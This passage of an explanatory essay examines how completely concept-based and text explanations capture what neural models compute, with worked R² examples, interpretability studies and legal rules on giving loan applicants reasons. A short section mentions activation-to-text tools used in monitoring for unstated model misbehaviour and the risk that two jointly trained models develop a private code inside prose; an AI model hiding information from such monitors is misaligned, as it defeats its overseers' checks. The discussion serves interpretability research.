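The main problem was false alarms. The descriptions had a specificity of around 80%, meaning the reader called about 80% of inactive features inactive. With 32,736 inactive features at each word, the other 20% comes to roughly 6,500 false alarms. Even if the reader found all 32 active features, only about one in 200 of the features it flagged would be active. At the same specificity, a vocabulary of 100 features with four active would produce about 19 false alarms. A larger vocabulary therefore needs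 much more exact descriptions. For false alarms not to outnumber correct detections, the reader in this experiment would have needed a specificity of 99.9%.

This also explains why a description can score well on its own and still be useless inside the model. Paulo and Belrose scored each description on 100 passages where the feature was active and 100 where it was not. A reader who judges 80% of each kind correctly scores 80%. But in ordinary text the average feature is active on only one word in 1,024, so nearly all of the errors are false alarms on the other 1,023. Rescaling the ratings removes many of these false alarms, but it also removes many features that should have been active.

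The experiment is a harsh test of one-sentence descriptions but only a weak test of language in general. A more careful describer could say what a feature does not respond to, and Paulo and Belrose suggest showing the describer pairs of very similar features to bring out such differences. A model stronger than Llama 3 8B might also interpret the same sentences better. The rewritten model beat the version with nothing in place of the block once the researchers calibrated the ratings by rescaling them with the real distribution of feature values. They expect a larger sample to have much the same effect, but the main experiment already needed 327 million predictions.

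### Thirty-two features of what people prefer

Much shorter lists of concepts can do well on narrower tasks. Developers train language models partly on human votes between two answers to the same question. A reward model learns to predict those votes but gives only a score. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences* found that 5 to 10 described concepts accounted for much of the preference signal in six collections of votes.

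In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) studied seven collections of answer pairs. They turned each answer into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its content, and subtracted one answer's numbers from the other's. They then used a sparse autoencoder to express the difference with 32 features, of which four on average were active for each pair. To name a feature, they gave a language model five pairs that differed strongly on it and had the model describe the difference, much as participants in the bail study described pairs of faces.

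The feature values predicted people's votes with an average AUC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model. Movva and colleagues report that the features achieved, on average, 67% of the reward model's advantage over guessing. Like other scores based on accuracy, this percentage doesn't measure how often the features and the reward model agree. But each pair has four active values, which leave less room for hidden information than the long lists where even random words worked well.

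The shortness of the list doesn't seem to explain the missing third. Movva and colleagues varied the number of features from 16 to 128, and the larger lists didn't predict votes any better, even though the extra features weren't all repetitions. For one collection, a list of 128 gave 72 distinct features with reliable descriptions, and a list of 32 gave only 24.

Part of the reason is that the features can't contain more information than the embeddings they are built on. The features recovered 84% of the embeddings' advantage over guessing and 67% of the reward model's, so the embeddings' advantage was only about 0.67 / 0.84 = 80% of the reward model's. Roughly 20 of the missing 33 percentage points were therefore out of reach for any list of features built on those embeddings, however long.

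The 67% also comes from the features' numerical values, not their written descriptions. To test the descriptions, Movva and colleagues gave a language model only a feature's description and asked which of two answers fit it better. Its choices correlated with the feature values at 0.33 on average. Squaring that gives about 11% of the variance, although the comparison is a little unfair because the judge could answer only "this one", "that one" or "neither", while the features vary continuously. The descriptions of about 20 of the 32 features did significantly better than chance. A surrogate using only the descriptions would probably recover less than 67%.

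The descriptions still capture something people care about. In one collection where voters explained their choices, 60% of the explanations matched at least one of the four features active for that pair, compared with 33% for four inactive features. Three outside researchers judged all 47 of the most predictive features clear and 41 of them helpful.

A clear description can still mislead. In one collection, answers that emphasised environmental sustainability were 34 percentage points less likely to win. After reading the examples, Movva and colleagues concluded that this was probably because sustainability had nothing to do with the questions. Dislike of environmentalism was a less likely explanation, since three quarters of the voters described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. Movva and colleagues recommend treating each description as a starting point and reading the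 cases behind it.

### Writing out a model's activity as text

A fixed list can describe each state of the model only as a combination of the same phrases. Some recent methods instead have a language model write a new description of each state. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) does this with several of Anthropic's Claude models. One copy of the model, the verbalizer, receives the activations at a single word and describes them in up to about 500 tokens (words or parts of words). Another copy, the reconstructor, predicts the activations from that text alone.

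Nobody knows independently what a given set of activations represents, so there is no correct text to compare an explanation with. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* instead scores an explanation by how accurately the activations can be reconstructed from it. The score is R², computed on the activations rather than on a model's outputs.

The score was 0.3 to 0.4 before the main training, when the verbalizer had only learned to imitate summaries of the preceding text, and 0.6 to 0.8 by the end. Paragraphs of ordinary-looking English can therefore carry most of the variance in a layer of a large model, far more than one might have guessed from the Pythia experiment. The two results aren't directly comparable, though, because Paulo and Belrose measured the effect on the model's predictions, which might depend heavily on a small part of the variance.

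The reconstructor might also be relying on something other than the explanations' meaning. It trains together with the verbalizer, so the two could develop a private code within the prose, which would be a form of leakage. In some early runs without the training on summaries, the text became gibberish while the score kept rising. For the final versions, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their paragraphs and translated them into French. Each change lowered the score only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the sentences' meaning.

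However, the explanations made false claims about the text the model was reading at a substantial rate, which stayed about the same as the score improved. Given a passage on Korean historical records, for example, the verbalizer named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than claims about details. Deleting a true claim usually hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but false claims on the right subject helped more than irrelevant ones. An invented chronicle still indicates that the passage is about Korean history, so it improves the score somewhat.

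An explanation can also score well by describing the model's input rather than how the model is using it. The explanations sometimes quoted the input word for word. If a lender's model had just processed a loan file, a good summary of the file might reconstruct much of the model's activity without mentioning why the model was about to refuse the applicant.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked some explanations by changing them. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the explanation at the line break mentioned a rabbit. They replaced the rabbit with a mouse throughout the explanation and changed related words such as "carrot", then rebuilt the activations from both versions and steered the model along the difference between them. About half the time, the second line ended in "mouse" or "house". This is causal but incomplete evidence that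 the explanation captured a plan for the rhyme.

Explanations also helped the researchers find a fault in training. An early version of the model sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the explanations kept mentioning a Russian-speaking user well before it switched to Russian. The researchers then found training examples in which somebody had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

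Other methods constrain the text more. *LatentQA* trains a model to answer open-ended questions about activations, using examples with known answers. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained similar question-answering models, rewording a question could move the scores by about 10 percentage points, and a leading question gave the model material for a false answer. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe improvements to a "lens" that reads out the concepts a model represents partway through its layers. The lens is simpler and picks up intermediate steps in the model's reasoning, but it returns separate words without showing how they relate.

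Anthropic's interpretability team has partly turned away from the long-term goal behind sparse autoencoders. Lindsey writes that the team used to aim to understand models fully, by decomposing them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. It now favours work that could help with safety within about 18 months, such as catching misbehaviour that a model doesn't mention in its written reasoning. The company already uses translations of internal activity into text in some of its monitoring, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reported a similar change of direction at Google DeepMind in December 2025. Both teams have decided that partial descriptions are more useful for now, though neither has shown that a complete one is impossible.

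### How many concepts can a person use?

If someone wrote an accurate description of every feature, the vocabulary would account for the model, but the account would be too long for anyone to follow. With 32 features active at each word in each of 12 layers, a 200-word answer would involve 76,800 active features.

People reach their limit much earlier. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-Based Explanations* (2023), Ramaswamy and colleagues explained an image model to people using different numbers of concepts and asked them to find those concepts in photographs. As the lists grew, people recognised a smaller share of the concepts present, and most preferred the shorter explanations. The researchers put the practical upper limit at 32 concepts, while existing methods used hundreds or thousands. The limit might be higher for a loan file than for a photograph if software filled in the concept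 values, but people would still have to weigh the concepts against each other.

The limit applies to what a person has to consider in one case, so a vocabulary can be longer if only a few of its concepts matter each time. The preference features fit well within this limit, with four of the 32 active. The text explanations fit less well. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues condensed them to two or three sentences, the reconstruction score fell substantially, whereas translating them into French made little difference. Some of the gap in any explanation short enough to read may therefore come from its length, even if every missing detail has a name.

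### New words and chess lessons

A new word can replace a long description. Hewitt and colleagues propose coining words for concepts that models have and people lack, and for human concepts that models capture imprecisely. A useful word has to be general enough to apply in many situations and specific enough to be informative in each.

To show how a model could learn such a word, researchers added one to a language model's vocabulary and trained only the numbers that represent it, leaving the model's existing weights unchanged. One word learned this way made the model keep to a requested length, and another made its answers more varied. These results show that a model can learn a new word from people without being retrained. But people already understand length and variety, so the results don't show whether a person could learn a word for something that only the model represents.

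An experiment in chess comes closer to that. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for unfamiliar concepts in AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. They searched its network for directions that separated the lines of play it chose from the weaker ones it had considered. They then kept only the concepts that were teachable, meaning another network could learn them from example positions, and that fit AlphaZero's games better than human games.

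Four leading grandmasters tried to solve positions that illustrated these concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves in them, and then tried new positions based on the same concepts. All four did better on the new positions. The lessons contained only positions and moves, without names or verbal definitions, so people can apparently learn at least some of what a network has learned before anyone has a word for it.

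The study had only four players and no comparison group who studied other positions, so some of the improvement may have come from practice or from getting used to AlphaZero's style. Finding a better move also doesn't prove that a player grasped the intended concept, since a different idea might lead to the same move. Schut and colleagues had already discarded the concepts that a second network could not learn from examples, so the grandmasters' success doesn't show how much of AlphaZero's skill people could learn in this way.

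## Does the gap measure what no lay explanation could convey?

The chess lessons are a challenge to the stronger reading of the gap. On that reading, if a surrogate built from named concepts misses 30% of the variation in a lender's scores, no lay explanation could convey that 30%. This conclusion depends on four premises:

1. The surrogate reproduces everything in the scores that named concepts could reproduce.
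2. Everything it misses belongs to the model's judgment of the applicants, and none of it is an accident of training.
3. A lay explanation could convey everything that the surrogate does reproduce.
4. A lay explanation can convey a reason only by naming concepts.

The gap can overstate what is inexpressible if premise 1, 2 or 4 is false, and can understate it if premise 3 is false.

### What people could name but the surrogate misses

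A surrogate can't reproduce the parts of a model's judgment that depend on concepts missing from the surrogate's list. In both the knee study and the bail study, adding such concepts shrank the gap. Nobody can list every concept that people have, so part of the remaining gap could always be due to a concept that was left out.

The surrogate may also have the right concepts but be unable to combine them. Suppose half of all applicants have high debt and half have a short payment history, independently of each other, and the lender's model deducts 20 points from those who have both. Anyone can follow that rule. But a surrogate that adds a fixed number of points for each property can't express it. The best such surrogate deducts 10 points for each property and adds 5 points for everyone, so it is off by 5 points for every applicant. The variance of the deductions is 75 and the mean squared error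 is 25, so

R² = 1 − 25/75 = 0.67

A third of the variation ends up in the gap, although one short sentence explains all of it.

### How much noisy ratings hide

Even a listed concept can seem to explain less than it does if people's ratings of it are noisy. In the bail study, two people's grooming scores for the same photograph had a correlation of only 0.14. The surrogate used the average of about 10.8 ratings per photograph, which is more reliable but still contains error. Ludwig and Mullainathan published enough figures to apply the standard statistical correction for this error.

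Suppose each rating is the photograph's true grooming score plus the rater's own error, and scale the ratings so that their variance is 1. A correlation of 0.14 between raters then means that true scores contribute 0.14 of the variance and errors contribute 0.86. Averaging 10.8 ratings leaves the true part unchanged and divides the error variance by 10.8. The reliability of the average, which is the share of its variance that comes from true scores, is

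0.14 / (0.14 + 0.86/10.8) = 0.64

Grooming had an R² of 0.0247 for the network's predictions. Dividing by the reliability gives an estimate for perfectly measured grooming:

0.0247 / 0.64 = 0.039

On this estimate, grooming accounts for about 3.9% of the variation instead of 2.5%.

The correction assumes that raters' errors are independent of each other and of the network's predictions. If all the raters gave lower grooming scores to people in grainy photographs, some of their agreement would come from photo quality, and the true reliability would be lower than 0.64. If grainy photographs also raised the network's predictions, some of the 0.0247 would have nothing to do with grooming. The formula also assumes that all raters are equally accurate, that every photograph has the average number of ratings, and that predictions change linearly with grooming.

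The most doubtful assumption is that each photograph has a true grooming score. With agreement this low, people may partly disagree about what "well-groomed" means. If so, a defendant told that he looked badly groomed would be given a reason that many people couldn't see in his photograph.

Noisy ratings explain little of the bail network's gap. The named features and guesses other than gender added about 0.077 to R². Even if all of them were as noisy as the grooming ratings, a rough correction would raise their contribution to 0.077 / 0.64 ≈ 0.12 and total R² from 0.27 to about 0.32.

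### Quirks of a single training run

Part of the gap may come from accidents of training, which is why premise 2 can fail. Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, measured how much such accidents matter in medicine. They trained 50 copies of each of four network designs on each of five kinds of medical image. The 50 copies in each group differed only in the random starting weights of the last layer. For 998 of the 1,000 copies, statistical tests could not distinguish their accuracy from that of the best copy in the same group.

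The copies still disagreed about individual patients. At least one of the 50 copies differed from the others on 1.2% of blood cell images with one design, and on 50% of breast ultrasounds with another. Since one differing answer was enough for an image to count, this doesn't mean that half the ultrasound diagnoses were random. The disagreements were concentrated on images that the copies often got wrong. But all the copies got some other images wrong in the same way, so a pattern that survives retraining can still be a mistake.

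This part of the gap may shrink as models improve. When Lockfisch and colleagues switched to a larger network, accuracy on breast ultrasounds rose from 84.7% to 89.1%, and the share of images on which all copies agreed rose by 12.8 percentage points. When a larger network was no more accurate, agreement barely changed.

The lending analyst can treat two retrained models like two raters. Suppose their scores have a correlation of 0.9. Of the variance of 100, the models then share 90, and the other 10 is peculiar to each training run. The surrogate's mean squared error was 30. If it reproduces none of the quirks, they account for 10 of that 30. Measured against the average score from many retrained models, its R² would be

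1 − 20/90 = 0.78

and the gap would fall from 0.30 to 0.22. The lender could tell an applicant that another training run would have produced a different score. That is easy to understand, but it isn't a reason that concerns the applicant, so the quirks don't contain a reason that words fail to convey.

Even after averaging, the remaining scores may not reflect a single set of reasons. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained groups of 100 networks that differed in their starting weights, the order of the training data, or which units were randomly switched off during training. When two networks gave the same answer, the researchers estimated which input features mattered most to each. Networks with similar accuracy could give the same answer while relying on different features. In data with separately recorded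 properties, such as a loan file, changing the starting weights generally produced the least overlap in those features. Apicella and colleagues caution that their estimates show which features are associated with an answer, not how the network computes it.

### Concepts that match the output without producing it

So far, the gap has been too large. It can also be too small, because a surrogate gets credit for any concept that correlates with the model's output, whether or not the model uses it.

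This leads to an underestimate only if the model uses something that people can't explain. In the earlier example of a model that responds to an animal's colour, a surrogate that uses "cat" gives the wrong explanation, but the right one, colour, is just as easy to state. Race in chest X-rays is a harder case, because networks recognise it from a signal that nobody has located. If a model's output depended on that signal, a surrogate that received each patient's self-reported race could reproduce the output almost perfectly, and the gap would be close to zero. The hospital could tell patients the important fact that the output followed race, but nobody could tell them what in the image the model had responded to.

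To test whether a model uses a concept, researchers change the concept and see what happens to the output. *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect* calls the result the causal concept effect:

effect of a concept = average output with the concept present − average output with it absent, everything else being equal

Yeh and colleagues point out that scores based on concept directions, such as those of Kim and colleagues, measure only an association between the concept and the output.

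With a loan file, the analyst can simply halve the recorded debt, leave everything else alone and run the model again. If her surrogate predicts a rise of 8 points and the score doesn't move, the surrogate was using debt as a proxy for something else. Photographs are harder to change. Measuring how much being male matters to a model that recognises doctors requires a picture of the same doctor as a woman. *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (2019) proposes using an image-generating model to make such pictures, and reports that the method captures at least part of the true effect.

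### Editing restaurant reviews one concept at a time

For *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) started with 2,299 restaurant reviews and paid online workers to rewrite them so that one aspect changed and the rest stayed the same. For example, a worker might turn praise for the lobster into a complaint but leave the description of a rude waiter unchanged. Other workers checked the edits and rated every text from one to five stars. The final collection had 15,089 texts.

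The researchers trained BERT, a language model, to predict the star ratings, and measured how much its predictions changed when an aspect went from negative to positive.

| Aspect | Change in people's ratings (stars) | Change in BERT's predictions (stars) |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

BERT responded to all four aspects, in the same order of importance as people did. But it gave noticeably more weight to service and ambiance than people did, so an explanation based only on how people rate restaurants would have understated the effect of those two aspects on the model.

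Abraham and colleagues then tested whether explanation methods could predict the effect of each edit. One method was a surrogate that predicted BERT's output from the four aspects. The baseline was BERT's output for a different review with the same aspects as the edited one. This baseline did best overall. The surrogate matched the best result on at least one of the three error measures, while ConceptSHAP and the concept-direction method did worse. We can therefore learn something about what a model uses from a surrogate fitted to correlations, but we need interventions to know how much.

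The results can be worse when an algorithm finds the concepts inside a model. *Explaining Language Models' Predictions with High-Impact Concepts* (2023) reports that switching off such concepts often had little or no effect on the predictions of the language models BERT and T5.

*LIBERTy* contains a harder test, with longer texts and at least eight concepts in each of its three tasks. The best method correctly identified the more influential of two concept changes 74% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. When GPT-4o rated job applicants' personal statements, race was among the three most influential concepts. Two methods for identifying the top three both left out race, and one listed age instead.

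The size of an effect also depends on what else changes. In the restaurant reviews, workers tried to keep the other aspects fixed. In *LIBERTy*, a change to one concept spreads to the concepts it influences, so changing an applicant's gender can also change their education and work experience. The rating may then shift even if the model ignores gender and responds only to education. Deleting a concept can instead hide the concept's effect. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) notes that a language model may still infer a person's race from their name when the text no longer states it. Replacing one race with another is less prone to this problem because the model may use the stated race instead of guessing.

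### A hundred nameable reasons

Premise 3 can also fail when the model uses every concept in the surrogate. Suppose a surrogate adds up 100 named properties that are uncorrelated and equally important, and its R² is 0.95, so the gap is only 0.05. An explanation that mentions five of the properties covers 5% of what the surrogate reproduces, which gives an R² of about 0.05. People can handle more than five concepts, but the practical limit was about 32 in the tests with photographs described earlier.

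Real properties overlap, so a summary can do better than this. If 20 of the 100 properties concern debt, "your debts are high" may convey most of what they contribute together. To find out how much of the model's judgment a person could follow, the analyst should refit the surrogate with only as many concepts as a person can use and report the gap for that shorter list.

### Showing instead of naming

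People can also learn what a model responds to without having names for it. In the bail study, participants learned to tell the altered faces apart before anyone asked them to describe the difference. Ludwig and Mullainathan explain that altered pictures can convey more than a map of important pixels. A map that highlights a cat's whiskers doesn't show whether longer or shorter whiskers would make the animal look more like a dog.

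*Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (Speith, Crook and colleagues, 2024) proposes treating understanding as a set of abilities. On this view, a participant who can tell which face the network will rate higher already understands something about the network, even if she can't say how she can tell. But her understanding is limited. Participants were right 67% of the time, only about a third of the way from guessing to perfect accuracy, and real faces differ in many more distracting ways than these pairs did.

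If a lay explanation has to use words alone, without pictures, premise 4 is closer to the truth. The gap would then concern the limits of verbal explanation, and people might still be able to learn what is in it. But even in words, a lender can compare an applicant with someone else ("your payments look more like hers than like his") without naming the property the two share.

### Simplified accounts that are false in detail

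*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that trying to explain opaque models, instead of building interpretable ones, is likely to perpetuate bad practices and could cause great harm. Part of the argument is that any explanation simpler than the model will be wrong somewhere, because if it always matched the model, people could use the explanation and discard the model. For example, if a surrogate agrees with the lender's model on 90% of applications, one applicant in ten gets reasons for a decision that the model didn't make.

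Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, accepts that these explanations work differently from the model and sometimes give different outputs. He argues that they can still give real understanding, because successful scientific models have the same faults. The ideal gas law falsely assumes that molecules don't interact, but students who learn it understand gases better. One model of why vampire bats share food assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually, which lets biologists see how sharing benefits bats in the long run without the complications of real populations.

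Fleisher argues that LIME, a popular explanation method, simplifies in similar ways. LIME makes small changes to a single case, records how the model's output changes, and fits a weighted sum to the results. The sum is simple enough to follow, and unimportant features get a weight of zero, so people can see what to ignore. LIME also focuses on small changes, which are often the ones people care about. A loan applicant, for example, may find it more useful to know the effect of a slightly higher income than of an enormous change in past borrowing.

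Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, replies similarly to the charge that such explanations "must be wrong", and tries to separate legitimate idealizations from deceptive explanations. Other philosophers doubt that falsehoods contribute to understanding at all. They think that the false parts of a scientific model only make it more convenient, and that any understanding comes from the true parts.

The comparison with science seems right to us, but it sets a high standard. Scientists know roughly when the ideal gas law stops working. To know the same about a surrogate, researchers would have to test it with interventions, and most of the methods that Abraham and colleagues tested could not beat a simple baseline. Fleisher concedes that explanation methods often give conflicting explanations and that successful uses may be rare at present.

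An applicant also can't learn what is in the gap from an idealized account of the lender's model, because the account leaves out the same 30% that the surrogate does. She may still learn a good deal about how the model treats debt, so a gap of 0.30 doesn't mean that 30% of her understanding is missing.

If a model that people can follow predicts repayment just as well as the opaque one, the lender doesn't need whatever is in the opaque model's gap, whether or not it can be put into words. Rudin thinks this is often possible. But according to Fleisher, many developers think that opaque models are significantly more accurate at tasks such as recognising images and translating text.

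### Properties with no human concept

Some of the gap may consist of properties that people have no concept for. Fleisher expects that even if we knew which features of the world a network tracks, many of them would seem inscrutable or arbitrarily pieced together.

Some philosophers find support for this in adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to fool a network, often pictures with changes too slight for people to notice. In one experiment, researchers altered pictures until a network mislabelled them, for example by calling a dog a cat. They then trained a second network only on the altered pictures, with the wrong labels. The second network labelled ordinary pictures correctly at a high rate, although every label in its training data looked wrong to people. The invisible changes must have carried information about what real cats look like. In a related experiment, removing features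 of this kind from the training pictures made networks harder to fool but also less accurate.

These features may be real patterns in the world that people can't see, or artefacts of how a network processes pictures, like flares from a camera lens. An artefact can help a network predict correctly and still mislead anyone who takes it for a property of the animal. Researchers could check whether the same feature appears in networks with different designs, since an artefact of one design is less likely to appear in the others.

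A property that people can't perceive may still have a lay explanation. Some birds can tell apart feathers that look identical to us, and biologists can measure the differences and describe them to anyone. The adversarial examples are good evidence that networks use information people don't notice, but they don't show that this information can't be explained.

### When the gap is a bound

Without further conditions, the gap is neither an upper nor a lower bound on what no lay explanation could convey. The table shows one possible breakdown of the lender's scores, using invented numbers and assuming that the parts are uncorrelated, so that their shares add up.

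| Part of the scores | Share of variance | In the gap? | Beyond lay explanation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, debt and payment history, used as the surrogate assumes | 0.58 | No | No |
| A pattern in payment timing that nobody can explain, where payment history happens to match it | 0.12 | No | Yes |
| The same pattern, where payment history doesn't match it | 0.09 | Yes | Yes |
| Quirks of the training run | 0.10 | Yes | No |
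| High debt combined with a short history | 0.06 | Yes | No |
| Time in the current job, which the analyst left out | 0.05 | Yes | No |

The gap is 0.30, but the inexpressible part is 0.12 + 0.09 = 0.21. If payment history matched 0.25 of the unexplained pattern instead of 0.12, and the first row shrank to 0.45, the inexpressible part would rise to 0.34, but the gap would still be 0.30.

The gap is an upper bound on what no lay explanation could convey, provided that a lay explanation can convey everything the surrogate reproduces. This requires a surrogate short enough for a person to follow, concept values free of leakage, and interventions confirming that the model responds to each concept as the surrogate predicts. Researchers can test all three conditions, at least approximately. If they hold and the gap is 0.05, at most 5% of the variation in the model's outputs is beyond lay explanation.

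The gap is a lower bound on what no lay explanation could convey only if the vocabulary includes every relevant concept people can name, with accurate values, and the surrogate can combine them in any way. The analyst would also have to remove the quirks of training and show that examples, pictures or longer descriptions couldn't convey the rest. She can average over retrained models and use a more flexible surrogate, but she can't show that nobody will think of another word or a better example. A small gap can therefore be good evidence that people could explain most of a model's judgment, but even a gap as large as the bail network's 0.73 doesn't show that any of it is inexpressible.

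## What would such a score tell a person who is owed reasons?

The gap describes a model's judgments across many cases, but a person refused a loan wants to know about her own case. European and American law both give her some right to reasons. Whether a completeness score could help her depends on what those reasons must contain.

### What the law requires

Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles a person to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a computer makes a decision by itself that significantly affects them. The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet, a credit-rating firm, had rated her a poor risk using an automated assessment. The Court held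 that she was entitled to a concise, intelligible explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, however complex the calculation.

The Court also held that neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough. An explanation that leaves nothing out, such as a list of every weight in a lender's network, can therefore fail. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell a person how far a change in her data would have changed the result.

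An expert for the Vienna court had wanted the woman to receive much more, including the formula, her value on each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the explanation. The Court of Justice didn't require all this. If a company objects that such material contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must show the material to a court or regulator, which decides how much the person may see. In principle, a court could use this procedure to test whether the stated reasons reproduce the company's scores.

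Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers decisions that a person makes based on an AI system's output. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, people are entitled to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of "the main elements of the decision taken". The article applies to most uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including credit scoring and hiring, but only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

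Article 86 has no practical effect yet. In the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the European Parliament and Council postponed the rules that classify these systems as high-risk until 2 December 2027. When the delay was still a proposal, the European Commission's *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025) explained that Article 86 might formally apply earlier but would bind nobody until some systems counted as high-risk. Systems already on the market on the new date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) adds that companies may sell more units of an unchanged system. A private lender could therefore keep using an old model and never owe an explanation under Article 86, though the GDPR would still cover its fully automated decisions.

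In the United States, Regulation B requires lenders to give the principal reasons for refusing credit. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, those reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. A lender must disclose a principal reason, such as the age of a car, even if its connection with creditworthiness is unclear. But the lender needn't explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short.

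The CFPB has withdrawn its guidance on applying these rules to AI. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), it had told lenders with complex models not to rely on the checklist in its sample forms if the listed reasons didn't specifically and accurately explain the lender's decision. Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025) lists that circular as withdrawn, and the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* page shows that an earlier circular on complex algorithms was also withdrawn in May 2025. The regulation and its official interpretation remain in place, and none of the three changes to Regulation B described in Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) concerns the statement of reasons.

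### No required share

None of these provisions sets a share of the decision that a lender must explain. "Principal reasons" and "main elements" are relative terms, so they can apply to factors that explain little of the decision. The CFPB thinks more than four reasons are unlikely to help an applicant, but four reasons would cover little of a score that depended on a hundred unrelated, equally important properties.

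The reasons an applicant is given also depend on whom she is compared with. The CFPB accepts a comparison with either applicants who barely passed or all applicants. Suppose an applicant's points for debt are 7 below the average of those who barely passed, and her points for income are 3 below. Debt is then the main reason. Compared with all applicants, who earn much more on average than those who barely passed, she might be 9 points short on debt and 10 short on income, which would make income the main reason.

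These methods assume that each factor contributes a known number of points. A neural network has no points to look up, so a lender has to estimate them, perhaps with a surrogate. This is risky under either legal system because the surrogate might use debt as a proxy for something else. "High debt" would then be neither a factor the model scored nor a principle it applied, however high the completeness score. Conversely, a lender could give accurate principal reasons without a high score.

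### How a 95% match can fail the people refused

Suppose 10,000 people apply for loans and the lender's model refuses 1,000 of them. A surrogate makes the same decision in 95% of cases, so its decision differs for 500 people. If the surrogate also refuses 1,000 people in total, it must approve 250 people whom the model refused and refuse 250 whom the model approved.

A quarter of the refused applicants would then receive reasons from a surrogate that would have approved their loans. If all 500 disagreements were about refused applicants, the share would be half.

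The lender could still send each of them a plausible notice. A method that picks out an applicant's worst factors will always find some, even if she passes comfortably. The notice might cite high debt even though her income more than made up for it in the surrogate.

Disagreements are also more likely for people close to the pass mark. The surrogate in our lending example typically misses the model's score by about 5.5 points. If its errors near the pass mark follow a bell curve centred on zero, it would approve about 36% of the applicants whom the model scored 2 points below the mark, but almost none of those 20 points below. Applicants who narrowly missed getting the loan would therefore be the most likely to receive the wrong explanation, and they are probably the people an accurate explanation could have helped most.

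In the Austrian case, the Vienna court saw clear signs that the information the woman received contradicted the decision. That information, which included a score, showed very good credit standing, while the actual profiling had rated her as not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet had told her that it gave certain social and demographic data equal weight. The judgment doesn't mention a surrogate, and the mismatch may have had another cause. But the Court of Justice of the European Union held that, if the mismatch was real, the company had to explain how it reached the actual result.

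### Measuring the gap for one applicant

A per-case measure would compare the model and the surrogate on the applicant's own file. Her shortfall is the distance between the pass mark and the model's score, and it has two parts:

pass mark − model's score = (pass mark − surrogate's score) + (surrogate's score − model's score)

An applicant's shortfall has two parts, one that the named properties predict and one that they leave unexplained. Suppose the pass mark is 60 and the model gives three applicants a score of 52 each.

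| Applicant | Surrogate's score | Shortfall predicted from named properties | Unexplained shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 51 | 9 | −1 |
| Ben | 58 | 2 | 6 |
| Carla | 63 | −3 | 11 |

All three applicants are 8 points short, and all three would see the same R² of 0.70 if the lender published it. Ana's income, debt and payment history are enough to account for her refusal. The same three factors explain only a quarter of Ben's shortfall. In Carla's case they favor approval, so her refusal was due to whatever the surrogate misses. The lender could send Ana an ordinary notice and have a person examine Carla's file.

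The lender has to fix the surrogate in advance, because if its weights varied by applicant, as in the local models of Craig and colleagues, the unexplained part could be zero for everyone. The lender would also have to change the named properties and rerun its own model to check that the model responds as the surrogate predicts.

Rerunning the model can also produce an explanation that doesn't depend on a surrogate. Suppose the lender raises Carla's recorded income in steps and finds that the model would have approved her with another €8,000 a year. That is exactly true of the model, however large the gap, and the Court thought this kind of explanation might be sufficient. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell (2017) recommended such explanations in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* because they can help people understand a decision, contest it or get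 a different one next time.

Yet the statement doesn't explain why Carla failed when applicants with her income, debt and payment history usually pass. The unexplained 11 points could come from her postcode, an error in her file or a pattern no one has identified. More income would have compensated for any of them. A useful report would therefore include the change that would have reversed the decision and the size of the unexplained part.

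It could also say how many retrained copies of the model would have refused her the loan. If 20 out of 50 would have approved it, chance differences in training influenced her result, and she would have a good argument for a second look.

### Should a large gap bar a model?

In *AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?* (2018), a committee of the British House of Lords concluded that nobody should deploy an AI system with a substantial impact on people's lives unless it can generate a full and satisfactory explanation of its decisions. The committee accepted that this might delay some uses of deep neural networks.

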